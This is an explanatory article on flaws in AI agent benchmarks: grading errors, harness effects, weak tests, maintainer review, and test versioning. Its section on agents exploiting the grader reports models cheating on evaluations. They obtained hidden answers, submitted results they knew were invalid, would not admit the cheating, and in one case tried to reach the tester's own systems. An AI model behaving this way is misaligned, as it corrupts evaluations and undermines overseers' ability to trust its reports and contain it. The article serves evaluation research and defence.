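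In March 2026, Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released τ³-bench with repairs to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The repairs correct expected actions, remove ambiguities and bring the grading closer to company policy. Many came from outside Sierra, including some from an Amazon audit of τ²-bench and several from Anthropic. Published scores need a version number, because two results on "the τ-bench airline tasks" may have been graded against different answer keys.

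### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95% mostly because of a change of harness, though the rise is sometimes used as an example of bad grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the test's maintainers, reports that the score rose from 42% to 78% when the model ran in Claude Code instead of their own harness, CORE-Agent. Repairs to the tasks and grading added the other 17 points.

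The maintainers had originally run each paper's code three times and used the variation to decide how far an answer could differ from theirs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the grader rejected even tiny differences, such as those from rounding. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. The maintainers checked the agent's answers to eight tasks by hand and accepted them. They removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

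When the test's developers built it, the best agent scored about 20%, so few agents got far enough to expose these faults. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by a slightly different method from the one the developers expected, and the grader marked those solutions wrong.

Changing the harness also reversed the ranking of two models. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% and Opus 4.5 scored 42%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 42% and Opus 4.5 scored 78%. The maintainers aren't sure why, but suggest that newer Claude models may work particularly well with Claude Code.

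The 95% score needs care in comparisons because it is the only one on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard with manual corrections. Other agents may have lost credit to the same faults, so correcting only the leader's score may exaggerate its advantage. It would be fairer to regrade every agent's saved answers under the new rules.

### Tests that pass unfinished work

False passes attract fewer complaints than false failures, since the agent's developer has little reason to object. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that added stronger tests to SWE-bench and found that agents had passed without a correct solution on 7.7% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and 5.2% in SWE-bench Verified. These shares are small, but the stronger tests changed 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where many agents had similar scores.

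To find weak tests, a developer can write solutions that are wrong in specific ways and see whether any pass, as with the negative controls in AGIBenchmark. Measuring which lines of code the tests run also helps, although a test can run a line without checking that its result is correct.

### Agents that exploit the grader

Some false passes happen because the agent looks for a way around the task. METR (2026) saw this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In some trials, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The measured 50% time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted such trials.

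| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits a buyer who needs the agent to do the work as instructed. This may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the trials with cheating avoids assuming that it couldn't, but doing so removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

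AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports that every model it tested for cheating on its hacking tasks tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. These are detected attempts, and AISI's monitor may have missed some. AISI also reviews trajectories by hand before publishing a result, and knows of no case where successful cheating affected its published scores.

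Asking the agent isn't a reliable check. Models didn't consistently admit to the behaviour when AISI asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

Broken tasks can make cheating worse. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Running the oracle solution beforehand is therefore a safety measure as well as a check on the score.

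How often agents cheat depends heavily on the opportunity. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in invented machine-learning tasks, and seven agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs, often submitting results that they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that stressed valid work reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, so instructions offer little protection when cheating is easy. CAISI reviewed trials on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and found that GPT-5 had passed by finding a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. It found no such cases for the other models it reviewed. These results suggest that cheating may affect only a few scores when it is harder. Testers should block shortcuts and still read the trajectories.

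### Would maintainers accept the code?

Code can also pass well-written tests and still not be good enough to use. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The five models that wrote them included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

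The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the work is bad. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated grader's scores. Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

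What counts as a false pass depends on what the test claims to measure. If success means fixing the reported problem, a passing change is a false pass only if it doesn't fix the problem or breaks something else. If success means code that the project can use, a passing change of poor quality is also a false pass. A company can't tell from a benchmark score alone which kind of success it measures.

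The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt each, while a human developer usually revises a change after the maintainer comments on it. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompts or feedback could solve many of the problems. The study covers three of the 12 projects, and the models it tested are now old. The reviewers also lacked the automated checks they normally use.

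METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that had failed the automated tests. It checked this on 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's figure is much higher, but it covers only problems that a strong model often failed. METR's sample is also small, so the true share of such problems could plausibly be as high as 19%.

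Some newer tests grade work by whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept. Cognition, which develops coding agents, reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. This approach brings the score closer to measuring useful work, but most teams would find it hard to put in as much labour.

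### Repairing a test and numbering its versions

A repair can make old and new scores incomparable, so users need to know what changed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses a three-part version number, and users can tell from each part what to do with their existing results.

| Part that increases | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | The tasks, instructions, tools or resources available to the agent | Rerun the trials |
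| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader, for example because it was too strict | Regrade the saved trials |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | The documentation, or a repair that affects only the oracle solution | Reuse the scores |

Version 4.0 required new trials because it changed the time and computing resources and removed eight tasks. Two were too easy, as all the latest models passed them five times out of five. Agents refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team also repaired 19 tasks.

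Removing easy tasks can lower a score even if the agent hasn't changed. If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks and the team removes eight that it always passes, its success rate falls from 70% to 67%. Plotting scores from both versions of the test set as one line would make the agent appear to have gotten worse.

Regrading trials takes much less compute than rerunning them, but it works only if the team has saved what the grader needs. This could be the final database and the agent's messages for a booking task, or the finished code and enough of the environment to run the new tests for a coding task. A team that saves only pass/fail scores will have to rerun every trial the first time it corrects an answer key.

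Before releasing a repaired grader, the team should run it on the oracle solution, the do-nothing agent and a set of trials that people have already labelled, because loosening a rule to accept one correct answer can let wrong ones through. The people who use a test are also a good source of corrections. The developer Z.AI helped repair 11 of the 28 tasks changed in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Terminal-Bench now publishes each reported fault along with the decision about whether it was real.
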